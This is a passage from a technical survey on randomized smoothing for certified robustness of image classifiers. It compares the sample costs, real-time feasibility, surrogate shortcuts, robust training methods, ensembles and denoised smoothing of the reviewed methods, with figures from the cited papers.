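When the goal is to find the radius itself, there is no threshold at which to stop sampling. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead limits how much smaller the radius may be than with a full sample of 100,000. Before processing any images, the method calculates, for each possible p, the smallest sample size that keeps this reduction within a limit such as 0.05, which takes less than a second. For each image, it then classifies 1,000 noisy copies, computes a rough confidence interval for p, looks up the sample size for both ends, and uses the larger.

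With a limit on the absolute loss, inputs with p near 1 receive the most samples, even though their votes are the least ambiguous. Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1, so a small improvement in the bound on p adds a lot of radius there and very little near p = 0.5.

On 500 ImageNet images, the adaptive method cut certification time from 962 minutes to 317 at σ = 0.5 and to 250 at σ = 1. At σ = 1, it used about 26,000 samples per image on average. Giving every image 26,000 samples takes the same time, but it lowered the average radius from 0.958 to 0.917, and the largest loss for any image was 0.35. The difference is largest at high radii. At radius 3.5, the adaptive method certified 13.4% of the images and the uniform one certified none, because 26,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 3.46σ.

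With fewer samples, some borderline inputs are no longer certified. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy was 31.8%, against 32.6% for uniform sampling. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, it was 49.4% against 52.0% at radius 0.5. The limit also allows the method to give up on any input whose full radius would be below 0.05. Chen and colleagues also tested a limit on the relative loss, which is fairer to small radii but saves fewer samples. A 5% limit still took about a third of the samples.

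The procedure also has a statistical weakness, because it uses the 1,000 pilot votes both to choose the sample size and in the final count, while the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the sample size does not depend on the votes. Drawing an entirely new final sample would fix this but require 1,000 more passes. A confidence sequence avoids the problem because it allows sampling to stop as soon as the interval for p is narrow enough. In Voráček's CIFAR-10 test, this took about 47,000 samples for a width of 0.02 and 200,000 for a width of 0.01.

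### Reusing an old certificate

A network needs new certificates after quantization (storing its weights at lower precision) or pruning (removing the smallest weights), but it usually gives the same answers as the original. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) introduces IRS, a method that uses this similarity.

When IRS certifies the original network, it stores the winning class, a lower bound p_L on the share of all noisy copies that the network assigns to that class, the individual votes and the random seeds that generated the noise. It then runs the compressed network on some of the same noisy copies and counts how often the two networks disagree. It uses this count to compute an upper bound ζ on the probability of disagreement. The compressed network must assign at least a share p_L − ζ of all noisy copies to the winning class, so its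 certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_L − ζ).

This saves samples because a probability near zero is easier to estimate precisely than one in the middle of the range. Suppose the old certificate has p_L = 0.897 and the networks disagree on three of 1,000 copies. Then ζ is 0.013 and the new radius is 1.20σ. If 90% of the compressed network's votes go to the winning class, fresh sampling at the same overall confidence gives a radius of 1.12σ with 1,000 copies and needs about 3,000 to reach 1.20σ.

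IRS has no benefit for very confident inputs. Even with no disagreements in 1,000 copies, ζ is 0.007, which would reduce a p_L of 0.9999 to 0.993. IRS therefore samples from scratch when p_L is above about 0.99.

Ugare and colleagues measured the time needed to reach the same average certified radius on 500 images after quantizing a network to 8 bits. Compared with certifying from scratch, incremental randomized smoothing (IRS) cut the time on CIFAR-10 from 2.91 to 0.71 hours, making it 4.1 times faster, but on ImageNet it was only 1.24 to 1.33 times faster. On an ImageNet network with 20% of its weights removed, IRS was slower than certifying from scratch at two of three noise levels, because the original and pruned networks disagreed too often. These figures exclude the time spent computing the original certificates. IRS also works only for inputs that already have a certificate, so it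 speeds up recertifying a test set but not certifying new queries in deployment.

### Spending the samples on a larger radius

Double sampling randomized smoothing (DSRS), which Linyi Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, aims to certify a larger radius with about the same number of samples. The standard radius has to allow for the worst case, a linear classifier with the same p. DSRS also measures the vote under a second noise distribution, which can rule out that classifier.

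For example, suppose that the network assigns 90% of the noisy copies to A under noise σ. The worst-case linear classifier has its boundary 1.28σ away, and under noise of σ/2 it would assign 99.5% of the copies to A. If the real network assigns 99.99% of them to A, it cannot be that classifier, and the provable radius is larger. If it assigns exactly 99.5%, the second sample does not increase the provable radius.

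In their later study of DSRS, Shu and colleagues split the usual 100,000 samples evenly between the two distributions, which makes both estimated vote shares less precise. If each bound also gets half of the failure probability, a unanimous vote among one distribution's 50,000 samples supports a radius of about 3.6σ by itself, down from 3.81σ with all 100,000. The second distribution has to make up for this loss before it can increase the certified radius.

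### What still needs many samples

Inputs whose p is close to the value the target radius requires need many samples under any stopping rule. If the gap is ε, even an optimal test that knows the true p needs about 2p(1−p)ln(1/α)/ε² samples on average, so halving the gap quadruples that number. When the target radius is close to zero, these are the inputs near the decision boundary. Showing that a class has a majority takes about 35,000 samples if it has 51% of the votes and about 3.5 million if it has 50.1%.

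For such inputs, a better network helps more than a larger sample. In an example that Horváth and colleagues modelled with 1,000 samples, replacing one network with an ensemble of 50 raised the expected radius by 191%. Drawing 50 times as many samples from the single network, which requires the same number of passes, raised it by only 28%.

Certifying a radius that is large relative to σ takes many samples even when the network never makes a mistake. The ceiling on the radius applies to adaptive procedures too, because showing that the share is above p takes at least about ln(1/α)/(1−p) unanimous votes, whatever their stopping rule. A radius of 3σ requires about 5,100 samples. A radius of 5σ requires 24 million, which would take about an hour for one CIFAR-10 image on Cohen and colleagues' GPU.

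## Can certified predictions be made in real time?

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Standard smoothing certification takes about ten seconds even for a small CIFAR-10 image, which is roughly 300 times too long. To keep up with the camera, a system can either use only the few noisy copies it can process in 33 milliseconds or replace the sampling with something faster. Several recent methods replace the sampling, but most of them weaken the guarantee and some no longer provide one.

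### How many passes fit into one frame

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports how long certification with 100,000 noisy copies took on three devices. The A100 is a data-centre GPU, the Jetson Orin Nano is a small computer with a GPU for robots and cameras, and the Raspberry Pi 4 is a hobbyist computer that ran the networks on its CPU. Dividing each time by 100,000 gives the time per pass, and from that the number of passes that fit in 33 milliseconds. The last column gives the largest radius that this many passes can certify at α = 0.001 if all of them vote for the same class and none are used for a pilot sample.

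| Hardware and network | Time for 100,000 passes | Passes in 33 ms | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 9.8 s | 336 | 2.05σ |
| A100, ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 123.5 s | 26 | 0.73σ |
| Jetson, SqueezeNet (CIFAR-10) | 33.3 s | 99 | 1.50σ |
| Jetson, ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 91.8 s | 35 | 0.92σ |
| Raspberry Pi, ShuffleNet (CIFAR-10) | 240.2 s | 13 | 0.22σ |
| Raspberry Pi, SqueezeNet (CIFAR-10) | 690.9 s | 4 | none |

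The Raspberry Pi running SqueezeNet cannot certify any prediction in time, because showing a majority at this confidence level requires at least ten unanimous votes.

These counts are optimistic because they assume that the hardware processes a few copies as efficiently as 100,000, but a GPU needs large batches to reach its full speed. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) reports times of 11.46 seconds for 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image, 129 milliseconds for 1,000 and 39 milliseconds for 100. At the 100,000-copy rate, 288 copies would take 33 milliseconds, yet even 100 took longer. Between 100 and 1,000 copies, each extra copy added 0.1 milliseconds. At that rate, 100 copies and a pilot of the same size would take 20 milliseconds, so roughly half of the 39 was a fixed delay.

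More GPUs raise throughput without necessarily shortening the delay. If 294 A100s each certified a different frame in rotation, they could certify every frame of the video, but each certificate would arrive 9.8 seconds after its frame. A car at 100 km/h travels about 270 metres in that time. Shortening the delay requires splitting the copies of a single frame across GPUs, and the fixed delay limits how much that helps.

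A fast GPU may be able to certify a small network's predictions at a modest radius within the time budget and keep the full guarantee. In Horváth and colleagues' test of staged sampling at radius σ, 200 passes were enough to settle three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images. At the A100's rate, 200 passes take about 20 milliseconds, not counting fixed delays. With a confidence sequence, the system can also stop at the deadline, however many passes it has run, and treat an undecided frame as uncertified.

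### When a frame needs its own certificate

A smoothed classifier is equally robust whether or not anyone calculates the radius. The certificate only identifies which predictions are protected. An operator needs it in real time if the system acts on it, for example by slowing a vehicle or calling a person when a prediction is uncertified. Even then, checking whether the prediction is certified at one chosen radius is usually enough.

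The certificate is useful even if the received image has already been perturbed. If the prediction is constant within distance r of the received image, and the attacker moved the original by less than r, then the original is within that distance and gets the same class.

A system that would act the same way with or without a certificate only needs the smoothed prediction. With 100 copies, a prediction takes about 10 milliseconds of computation for the CIFAR-10 network on the A100, but about 124 milliseconds for the ImageNet network, which is nearly four frames.

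Certificates computed beforehand also work for inputs the operator already has, such as a stored image archive, but not for video, because the certificate of one frame rarely covers the next. On ImageNet, even a certified radius of 1.0 does not cover a change of one brightness step in every pixel value.

### Predicting the vote with a second network

Bhardwaj and colleagues train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the result of the sampling. They first run 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image through the base classifier and record the share of votes for each class. The surrogate learns to output these shares from the clean image alone.

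For a new image, the base classifier labels 100 noisy copies, and the method picks the most common label. If the surrogate's top class matches, the method multiplies the surrogate's predicted vote share for that class by 100,000, treats the product as if it were a real vote count, and computes a radius with the Clopper-Pearson bound. Otherwise, it abstains.

Certifying a prediction with the surrogate takes 18 to 25 milliseconds, depending on the surrogate's size. This is 460 to 640 times faster than full sampling and fits into one frame. Lin and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds for the same method on an A100, which is too long for one frame. The offline work consists of 180 to 190 hours of sampling and at most 70 minutes of training. The time saved exceeds the time spent on this work after about 58,000 certificates, but a new base classifier or noise level requires new sampling.

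At σ = 0.25, the smallest surrogate gave a certified accuracy of 58.5% at radius 0.25 and 42.3% at radius 0.5, compared with 63.2% and 43.1% for sampling. However, the surrogate's radii are estimates rather than certificates. The Clopper-Pearson bound accounts for chance in a random sample, but the surrogate's output is not a random sample, and the bound does not cover errors that come from what the surrogate failed to learn.

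At σ = 0.25, the surrogate's predicted radius exceeded the sampled one on about a fifth of the test images, by an average of 27% to 33%. Most of this excess is probably real error, because using 100,000 samples underestimates the radius by only about 1.5% at the typical radius of these images. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate's estimates lack a mathematical foundation.

### Replacing the noise with a formula

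Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), the method that Lin and colleagues propose, needs neither a surrogate nor a base classifier trained on noisy images. It calculates approximately how noise would affect the network:

1. It runs the clean image through the network and computes how each feature before the last layer would change with each pixel.
2. It assumes that the features change in a straight line as noise is added. The class scores then follow an approximately Gaussian distribution, which the method widens to allow for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
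3. It replaces this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities that a computer can sample quickly.
4. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the top class wins, and puts the count into the Clopper-Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

The headline speedup of 494 times is for SqueezeNet on the Raspberry Pi, where the time per image fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds. On the Jetson, the method took 1.2 to 2.8 seconds and was 28 to 33 times faster than sampling. On the A100, it took 0.7 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds for ImageNet. Even the fastest time, 0.7 seconds, is a delay of about 21 frames at 30 frames per second.

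Lin and colleagues' theory does not support their claim that LBS preserves formal robustness guarantees. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower bound on the share of noisy copies of the input that the actual network assigns to the top class, and LBS never runs the network on noisy copies. Its confidence bound covers only the random error in sampling the Dirichlet distribution. If that distribution does not match the network's behaviour, drawing more samples reduces the random error but does not correct the mismatch.

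The straight-line assumption in step 2 is the main problem. It is accurate for small changes to the input, but at σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of 28, about half the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. Lin and colleagues do not bound the resulting error. They prove a bound on the error of step 3, assuming that the class scores vary little, but the method does not subtract even that error from the vote share.

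Their own results show how large the mismatch is. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, LBS reported a certified accuracy of 75.2% at radius 1.0. That radius means that the network assigns the correct class to more than 97.7% of an image's noisy copies. Sampling the same kind of network with 100,000 copies could confirm even an 84% share for only 0.8% of the images. The LBS radius is therefore false for the smoothed classifier on about three quarters of the images. It might still be true of the base network on clean images, but no theorem shows that, and adversarial examples fool ordinary networks of this kind.

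LBS's certified accuracies, including 85.4% at radius zero, are therefore not comparable with those from sampling. Training the network on noisy images greatly helps sampling by making the network's vote steadier, but it slightly lowered LBS's results. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to a poorer fit of their approximation.

### Calibrating the surrogate

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, also train a surrogate on sampled votes, but then measure its errors and correct for them. They start from a copy of the base classifier and retrain only its last part, using the votes of 10,000 noisy copies per training image. The correction uses a separate calibration set:

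1. The surrogate predicts a class and a vote share q for each calibration image.
2. Sampling gives a lower bound on the true share for that class. The difference between q and the bound is the surrogate's error.
3. The method sorts the errors and picks an offset δ that is at least as large as, say, 95% of them.

The surrogate runs once for each new image. If q − δ is above one half, the method returns the surrogate's class with radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). This use of past errors to bound future ones, called conformal calibration, requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

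Park and colleagues report certified accuracy at radius zero, which counts every correct image with any certificate at all:

| Data set | Sampling, 10,000 copies | RRISE, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.8% | 33.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.0% | 27.4% |

They added the same calibration to Bhardwaj and colleagues' surrogate, which then reached 72.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 17.8% on CIFAR-100. Calibration therefore cannot make up for a surrogate that predicts the votes badly.

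The comparison uses a failure level of 25% for both methods, while Cohen and colleagues used 0.1% in their experiments. A stricter level needs a larger offset δ. To reach 0.1% with 1,000 calibration images, δ would have to be at least as large as the largest error among them, and if that error is 0.5 or more, no image gets a certificate. Using a single offset for all images also reduces large radii the most. With δ = 0.05, the radius is only 1.64σ even when the surrogate outputs a share of 100%. Comparing the two methods at radius zero therefore favours the surrogate most.

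For CIFAR-10, the offline sampling takes 500 million passes, or about 14 hours at 0.1 milliseconds each. Against a method that uses 10,000 passes per query, it breaks even after about 50,000 queries. Against two adaptive sampling methods, Park and colleagues report break-even points of about 210,000 and 180,000 queries, but their formula and average pass counts (5,883 and 7,281) give about 85,000 and 69,000.

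Sampling does not need 10,000 copies for this task, though. With 500, it certified 71.0% of the CIFAR-10 images, which raises the break-even point to about a million queries. A surrogate trained on the votes of 500 copies was nearly as good (70.4%), so the offline sampling could also use 20 times fewer copies. The stronger argument for RRISE is its short delay, since every device in the first table can finish one pass within a frame but not 500.

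### Guarantees for each input and guarantees on average

With sampling, the 0.1% failure probability applies to each input separately, even one an attacker chose. Sampling again with fresh noise gives an independent check.

RRISE's guarantee is marginal, so it holds on average over inputs. A failure level of 5% allows 50 wrong bounds among 1,000 images. If stop signs make up 2% of the images, the surrogate could be wrong about every stop sign and still meet the guarantee. Running the surrogate again would not correct these errors, because it gives the same answer each time.

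*RRISE* proves that, for a new image from the calibration distribution, the smoothed classifier gives the surrogate's class everywhere within the radius around that image. This guarantee does not cover an image that an attacker has already altered, because such an image does not come from that distribution. The smoothed classifier would still classify the altered image correctly if the original was correctly classified and had a valid certificate covering the change. But the system runs the surrogate, which could give the altered image a different class and a large radius without contradicting the theorem. An operator who needs protection against attacks would therefore have to predict with the smoothed classifier, which requires the slow noisy passes again.

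### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also gives a guarantee that holds on average, but this one covers altered images. Its method, ProxC, gives a yes-or-no result for a fixed radius r. It adds noise to the received image once and runs the network on it. The result is yes if the class score is above a threshold. The prediction comes from a majority vote over 50 noisy copies.

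To set the threshold, the method first runs the ordinary sampling certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. Images that pass cannot lead to a false approval, because no perturbation within r changes their prediction. The method then chooses the lowest threshold at which it rarely approves the images that failed.

This has to remain true after an attack, and the noise makes that possible. The approval is a vote on a noisy input, so its probability can change only gradually as an attacker alters the image. The formula that gives the smoothing radius also limits this change. To keep false approvals below 5% on attacked images at σ = 0.5, the calibration has to keep them below 2.7% on clean images for r = 0.14, and below 0.4% for r = 0.5.

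The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future images are approved even though an attack within r has changed their prediction. Only the original images, before any attack, have to come from the calibration distribution. The 5% is a share of all images, so at r = 0.5, where the method approved 29% of them, the guarantee would allow about one approval in six to be false. The measured rate was far lower. The table shows Zargarbashi and colleagues' results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5.

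| Radius | Certified accuracy, sampling | Certified accuracy, ProxC | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

At r = 0.75, this version certified nothing. Certification at that radius requires showing that the clean rate is below 0.083%, which takes about 1,200 calibration images, and the experiments used at most 500. A variant with 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image does reach this radius. With a larger vision transformer, it approved 38.9% of the images, compared with 59.8% for sampling.

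Certifying 500 images offline with 2,000 copies each takes a million passes, which is less than 20 minutes for a ResNet-50 at about one millisecond per pass. At query time, the approval takes one pass and the vote for the class takes 50, for a total of 51, compared with 2,000 for sampling. At Voráček and Hein's rate of 0.87 milliseconds per pass, the 51 passes take 44 milliseconds, slightly over the budget. A faster variant takes both the class and the approval from one noisy pass, and its guarantee covers the class predicted from that single copy.

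An operator can also run the full sampling certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. This certifies the same share of images as sampling alone and reduces the average from 2,000 passes per image to 829. This fallback does little for real-time use, because roughly four in ten images still have to wait for the full certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest their method for tasks that can tolerate occasional false approvals, such as auditing large data sets, monitoring robustness and deciding which queries to send to a compute-intensive certificate.

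Lipschitz networks are an alternative when every frame needs a guarantee, since they need only one pass. The largest LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at radius 0.14, about seven points below ProxC. Its certificates do not depend on the input distribution.

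## How much extra training does randomized smoothing require?

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images gets almost no certificates from it, because a certificate requires the network to classify most noisy copies of an image correctly. At σ = 0.5, the noise on each pixel value has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white. This is much larger than the small differences between neighbouring pixels that the network's first layers use to detect edges and textures, so the later layers receive patterns that hardly ever occurred in training. As a result, the correct class rarely gets half of the votes.

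Lin and colleagues measured the effect by smoothing networks they had trained with and without noise. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples per image.

| Data set and training images | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
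| ImageNet, noisy | 56.5% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images does worse than a classifier that gives every image the same label, which would score 10% in each column.

One remedy is to put a denoising network in front of the classifier, which avoids retraining it. The other is to train the classifier on noisy images, which takes between one and almost 90 times as much computation as standard training, depending on the method.

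### Noise augmentation

The simplest method, noise augmentation, adds Gaussian noise to each training image, drawn anew each time the image is used, and a training step still takes about T. In their study of ensembles, Horváth and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network (ResNet-110) on CIFAR-10 this way in 1.74 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti. Certifying 500 test images with the same network took 4.12 hours.

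Randomized smoothing requires extra training mainly because each noise level usually needs its own network. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with many noise levels in *Robust and Accurate*, and each network was competitive only near the level it was trained on. An operator who wants a choice between high accuracy and large certified radii therefore has to train several networks. Training for three noise levels takes about 5.2 hours, compared with 1.74 for one, which is still little compared with certification.

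*Robust and Accurate* also describes how to adjust this trade-off without retraining, by combining a smoothed network with an ordinary, more accurate one. If the smoothed network's outputs are confident enough under noise, the system uses that network's prediction and certificate. Otherwise it uses the ordinary network's prediction, which has no certificate. The system chooses between the networks by a smoothed vote, so an attacker cannot change the choice within the certified radius. On ImageNet, the smoothed network alone classified 57.2% of images correctly and certified 42.2% at radius 1.0. With a strict confidence threshold, the combination classified 80.0% correctly and certified 28.2% at the same radius.

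### Making the noisy copies agree

Noise augmentation trains the network to classify each noisy copy of an input correctly, but the certified radius depends on the share of copies that get the same label. Raising the correct label's share from 90% to 99% increases accuracy on noisy copies by only nine percentage points but makes the radius 82% larger.

Consistency regularization, which Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin introduced in 2020, runs several noisy copies of each image through the network and adds a penalty to the loss when the predicted class probabilities differ. The compute grows in proportion to the number of copies, and two are enough for good results, so a training step should take about 2T. In line with this estimate, Horváth and colleagues' ResNet-110 took 3.31 hours to train with consistency regularization, 1.9 times as long as with plain noise augmentation.

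MACER, which Runtian Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2020, directly trains the network to have a larger certified radius. It averages the network's class probabilities over noisy copies of the input, uses that average in place of the vote share in the radius formula, and adds a penalty when the resulting radius is too small. It uses probabilities because votes change in jumps and so provide no gradient. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* reports that training a ResNet-110 with MACER took 20.9 times as long as standard training on a V100 GPU. That figure is for training until the loss stops improving, so it reflects both the number of passes through the data and the work per step.

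### Attacking the smoothed classifier

SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, look for a perturbation that lowers the correct class's average probability over noisy copies. With m noise patterns δ₁ to δₘ, and F_y for the probability that the base classifier gives the correct class, the attack searches for

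$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \left[ -\log\left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} F_y(x'+\delta_i) \right) \right]$$

Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that averages the noisy copies' losses instead of their probabilities, and found it ineffective. That attack searches for an image that fools the base classifier despite the noise, whereas SmoothAdv targets the average probabilities, which approximate the vote.

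For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. It draws m noise patterns.
2. It takes M attack steps. Each one runs the network on m noisy copies of the current perturbed image and uses the gradient to move the image.
3. It adds the same m noise patterns to the final perturbed image and trains on the m resulting copies.

The attack runs a forward and a backward pass on each of the m noisy copies at each of its M steps, which makes mM pairs of passes. The weight update adds another m pairs. If each pair takes T, a training step takes about m(M+1)T, or 88T with m = 8 and M = 10.

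Horváth and colleagues trained with these settings at σ = 0.25, which took 103 hours, 59 times as long as plain noise augmentation. The formula overestimates the time mainly because it counts each attack step as a full training step. The backward pass of a training step calculates gradients for both the layer outputs and the weights, and each of these takes about as much computation as the forward pass. An attack doesn't need the weight gradients, so a program that skips them takes about two thirds of T per attack step. The total is then 8 × (10 × ⅔ + 1)T, or about 61T. For m = 2 and M = 10, the same correction gives 15.3T, close to the measured factor of 15.8.

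Smaller settings take much less compute. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used a single noise pattern with one or two attack steps, which takes 2T to 3T. Their best networks certified 56% of images at radius 0.5 and 28% at radius 2.0, compared with 49% and 19% for Cohen and colleagues' networks. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv raised the best result from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0.

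For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues also chose the best network for each radius from a grid of four noise levels, four attack sizes, two attack algorithms, four values of m and five values of M. These 640 combinations require an average of 26T per step, so training all of them would take as much computation as about 16,800 standard training runs.

Pretraining on ImageNet and adding unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 81% at radius 0.25, but made no real difference at radius 1.0 or above. Salman and colleagues' best network certified 68.2% of the images at ℓ2 radius 0.435, where the ball contains the ℓ∞ cube of 2/255. This is higher than the 64.4% of the best bound-based method in *CTBENCH*, although smoothing's guarantee is probabilistic and the network may have benefited from the extra data.

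### What the extra training buys

Horváth and colleagues certified ResNet-110 networks trained with each of the four methods on the same 500 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives their certified accuracies at σ = 0.5. Training time is relative to plain noise augmentation, and the MACER figure is the slowdown measured on the V100. The last column is the gain at radius 1.0 divided by the extra training time, measured in plain training runs.

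| Training method | Training time | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Points gained per extra run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 1 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% | – |
| Consistency | 1.9 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% | 15.5 |
| SmoothAdv | 15.8 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% | 1.0 |
| MACER | about 21 | 62.4% | 48.2% | 33.2% | 19.8% | 0.6 |

Consistency regularization gains by far the most accuracy for the extra training it requires. It adds 14 points at radius 1.0 for less than one extra training run, and loses fewer than three points at radius zero. SmoothAdv is 1.2 points better at radius 1.0, but with 500 images that difference could be due to chance. Its lead at radius 1.5 is larger, but its accuracy at radius zero is more than ten points lower.

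The SmoothAdv time in the table may be too high. Horváth and colleagues list the same time for σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, but their settings for σ = 0.5 use only two attack steps and should take about five times as long as plain training. Even at that lower time, SmoothAdv would gain only about four points per extra run.

The benefit of SmoothAdv depends on the noise level. At σ = 0.25, the SmoothAdv network took 103 hours to train and certified 54.2% of images at radius 0.5, while the consistency network took 3.3 hours and certified 57.2%. At σ = 1, SmoothAdv certified more images than the consistency network at radius 1.0 (32.2% against 28.0%).

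An operator who certifies every query soon spends more time on certification than on the extra training. At Horváth and colleagues' rate of about 30 seconds per image, the extra training for consistency regularization takes as long as certifying 190 images. The SmoothAdv network that takes longest to train needs an extra 101 hours, enough time to certify about 12,000 images. Training time matters more to researchers, who train many networks and certify only a few hundred images with each.

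### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the class scores of several networks that differ only in their random starting weights and training noise. Noise on the input moves each network's scores up or down, and averaging cancels part of this movement, so the vote becomes steadier. If ζ is the correlation between two networks' movements, an ensemble of k networks has

$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

times the variance of a single network. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, three networks reduce the variance by a third and ten by 45%, but no number of networks can reduce it by more than half. The experiments show the same diminishing returns, with most of the improvement coming from the first three to five networks.

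An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as long to train as one network and, with standard sampling, ten times as long to certify. At σ = 0.5, ten ResNet-110s with plain noise augmentation took 17.4 hours to train and certified 29.8% of the images at radius 1.0, compared with 22.0% for one. Lin and colleagues found almost the same gain in their 2026 comparison, from 21.8% to 29.5%. But a single network trained with consistency regularization certified 36.0% after 3.3 hours of training, and ten of them certified only 38.6%.

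Certifying each image takes about 270 seconds longer with ten networks than with one, so after about 210 images the extra certification time exceeds the additional 15.7 hours of training. Adaptive sampling can remove much of the extra certification time, but only when the operator has fixed a target radius in advance.

An ensemble of small networks can achieve a larger certified radius than one large network in less time. With plain noise augmentation at σ = 0.25, three ResNet-20s had an average certified radius of 0.486, compared with 0.450 for one ResNet-110. The three networks together took 1.2 hours to train and about 2.5 hours to certify 500 images, while the ResNet-110 took 1.74 and 4.12 hours. With consistency regularization, matching the ResNet-110 required five ResNet-20s, so the ensemble no longer saved time.

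On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 with consistency regularization took 85 hours on four GPUs, or 340 GPU-hours, so an ensemble of three takes about 1,020 GPU-hours. At σ = 1, the ensemble certified 37.2% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 35.0% for the best single network, and 28.6% at radius 2.0, compared with 24.4%.

### Transferring robustness from an existing network

When an organisation replaces a network with a better architecture, it normally has to repeat the full robust training. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* proposes certified robustness transfer, which uses the old network as a teacher for the new one (the student). At each training step, both networks receive the same noisy images, and the loss is the distance between their class probabilities. If the student's probability for the correct class is close to the teacher's on most noisy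 copies, the student should get similar certified radii.

The only extra work is a forward pass through the teacher. If both networks are the same size, a step takes about 1.3T, whichever method trained the teacher.

The experiments used a ResNet-110 teacher trained with SmoothMix, a method that trains on mixtures of clean and adversarial images and takes about five times as long as standard training. Training three newer architectures on CIFAR-10 by transfer took 11.7 hours in total, compared with 96.2 hours with SmoothMix. That is a saving of 88%, or 68% if the 19 hours needed to train the teacher are included. The students were at least as robust as the networks trained directly. For example, the RegNetX student certified 59.4% of the test images at radius 0.5, compared with 56.4% for a RegNetX trained with SmoothMix. Robustness also did not fall over three successive transfers in which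 each student became the teacher for the next architecture.

A small teacher can also train a larger student. Training a ResNet-20 with SmoothMix and then transferring to a ResNet-110 took 10.1 hours in total, about half as long as training the ResNet-110 directly. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell by only 1.1 points.

These savings are relative to SmoothMix, which takes a lot of computation to train. At σ = 0.25, Horváth and colleagues' consistency network certified 57.2% of images at radius 0.5, almost the same as SmoothMix's 57.4% with the same architecture. Consistency regularization takes about 2T per step and needs no teacher, so transfer saves only about a third of the computation relative to it.

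On ImageNet, transfer from a small teacher also lost much more robustness. ResNet-50 students of ResNet-18 teachers had about the same average certified radius as their teachers, which was 12% to 17% smaller than that of ResNet-50s trained directly. For SmoothAdv, the average radius was 0.684 with transfer and 0.820 without. An operator who wants the full benefit of a larger network on ImageNet would still have to run robust training at that size at least once.

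## What does it cost to smooth a large pretrained model with a diffusion denoiser?

Noise-augmented training must be repeated for every new classifier and usually for every noise level. This is burdensome for large pretrained models, and customers of a commercial image-recognition service cannot retrain the model at all. The alternative is to denoise each noisy copy of the input before passing it to the unchanged classifier. This avoids retraining, but with the best denoisers each vote takes almost 30 times as long as with a ResNet-50.

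### A denoiser in front of the classifier

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoising network D in front of a pretrained classifier f. For each noisy copy x + δ, D estimates the clean image and f labels the estimate, so f(D(x + δ)) serves as the base classifier.

The certificate still holds, because the smoothing theorem covers any base classifier, including the denoiser D followed by the classifier f. The noise is added before the denoiser runs, so the radius applies to changes in the original input. A poor denoiser makes the vote less decisive and the radius smaller, but it cannot make a certificate false. The guarantee covers only the majority vote of the combined system, and the classifier on its own is as easy to fool as before.

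Earlier defences used denoisers to remove the adversarial perturbation, but stronger attacks broke those defences. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the operator added.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. One of their losses measures the squared difference between the denoised and clean images. Another, the stability loss, penalises the denoiser when the classifier labels the two images differently. This loss needs gradients from the classifier. Commercial services do not provide them, so for these services they trained the denoiser with other classifiers as stand-ins. They applied the method to four such services, including Google's and Amazon's.

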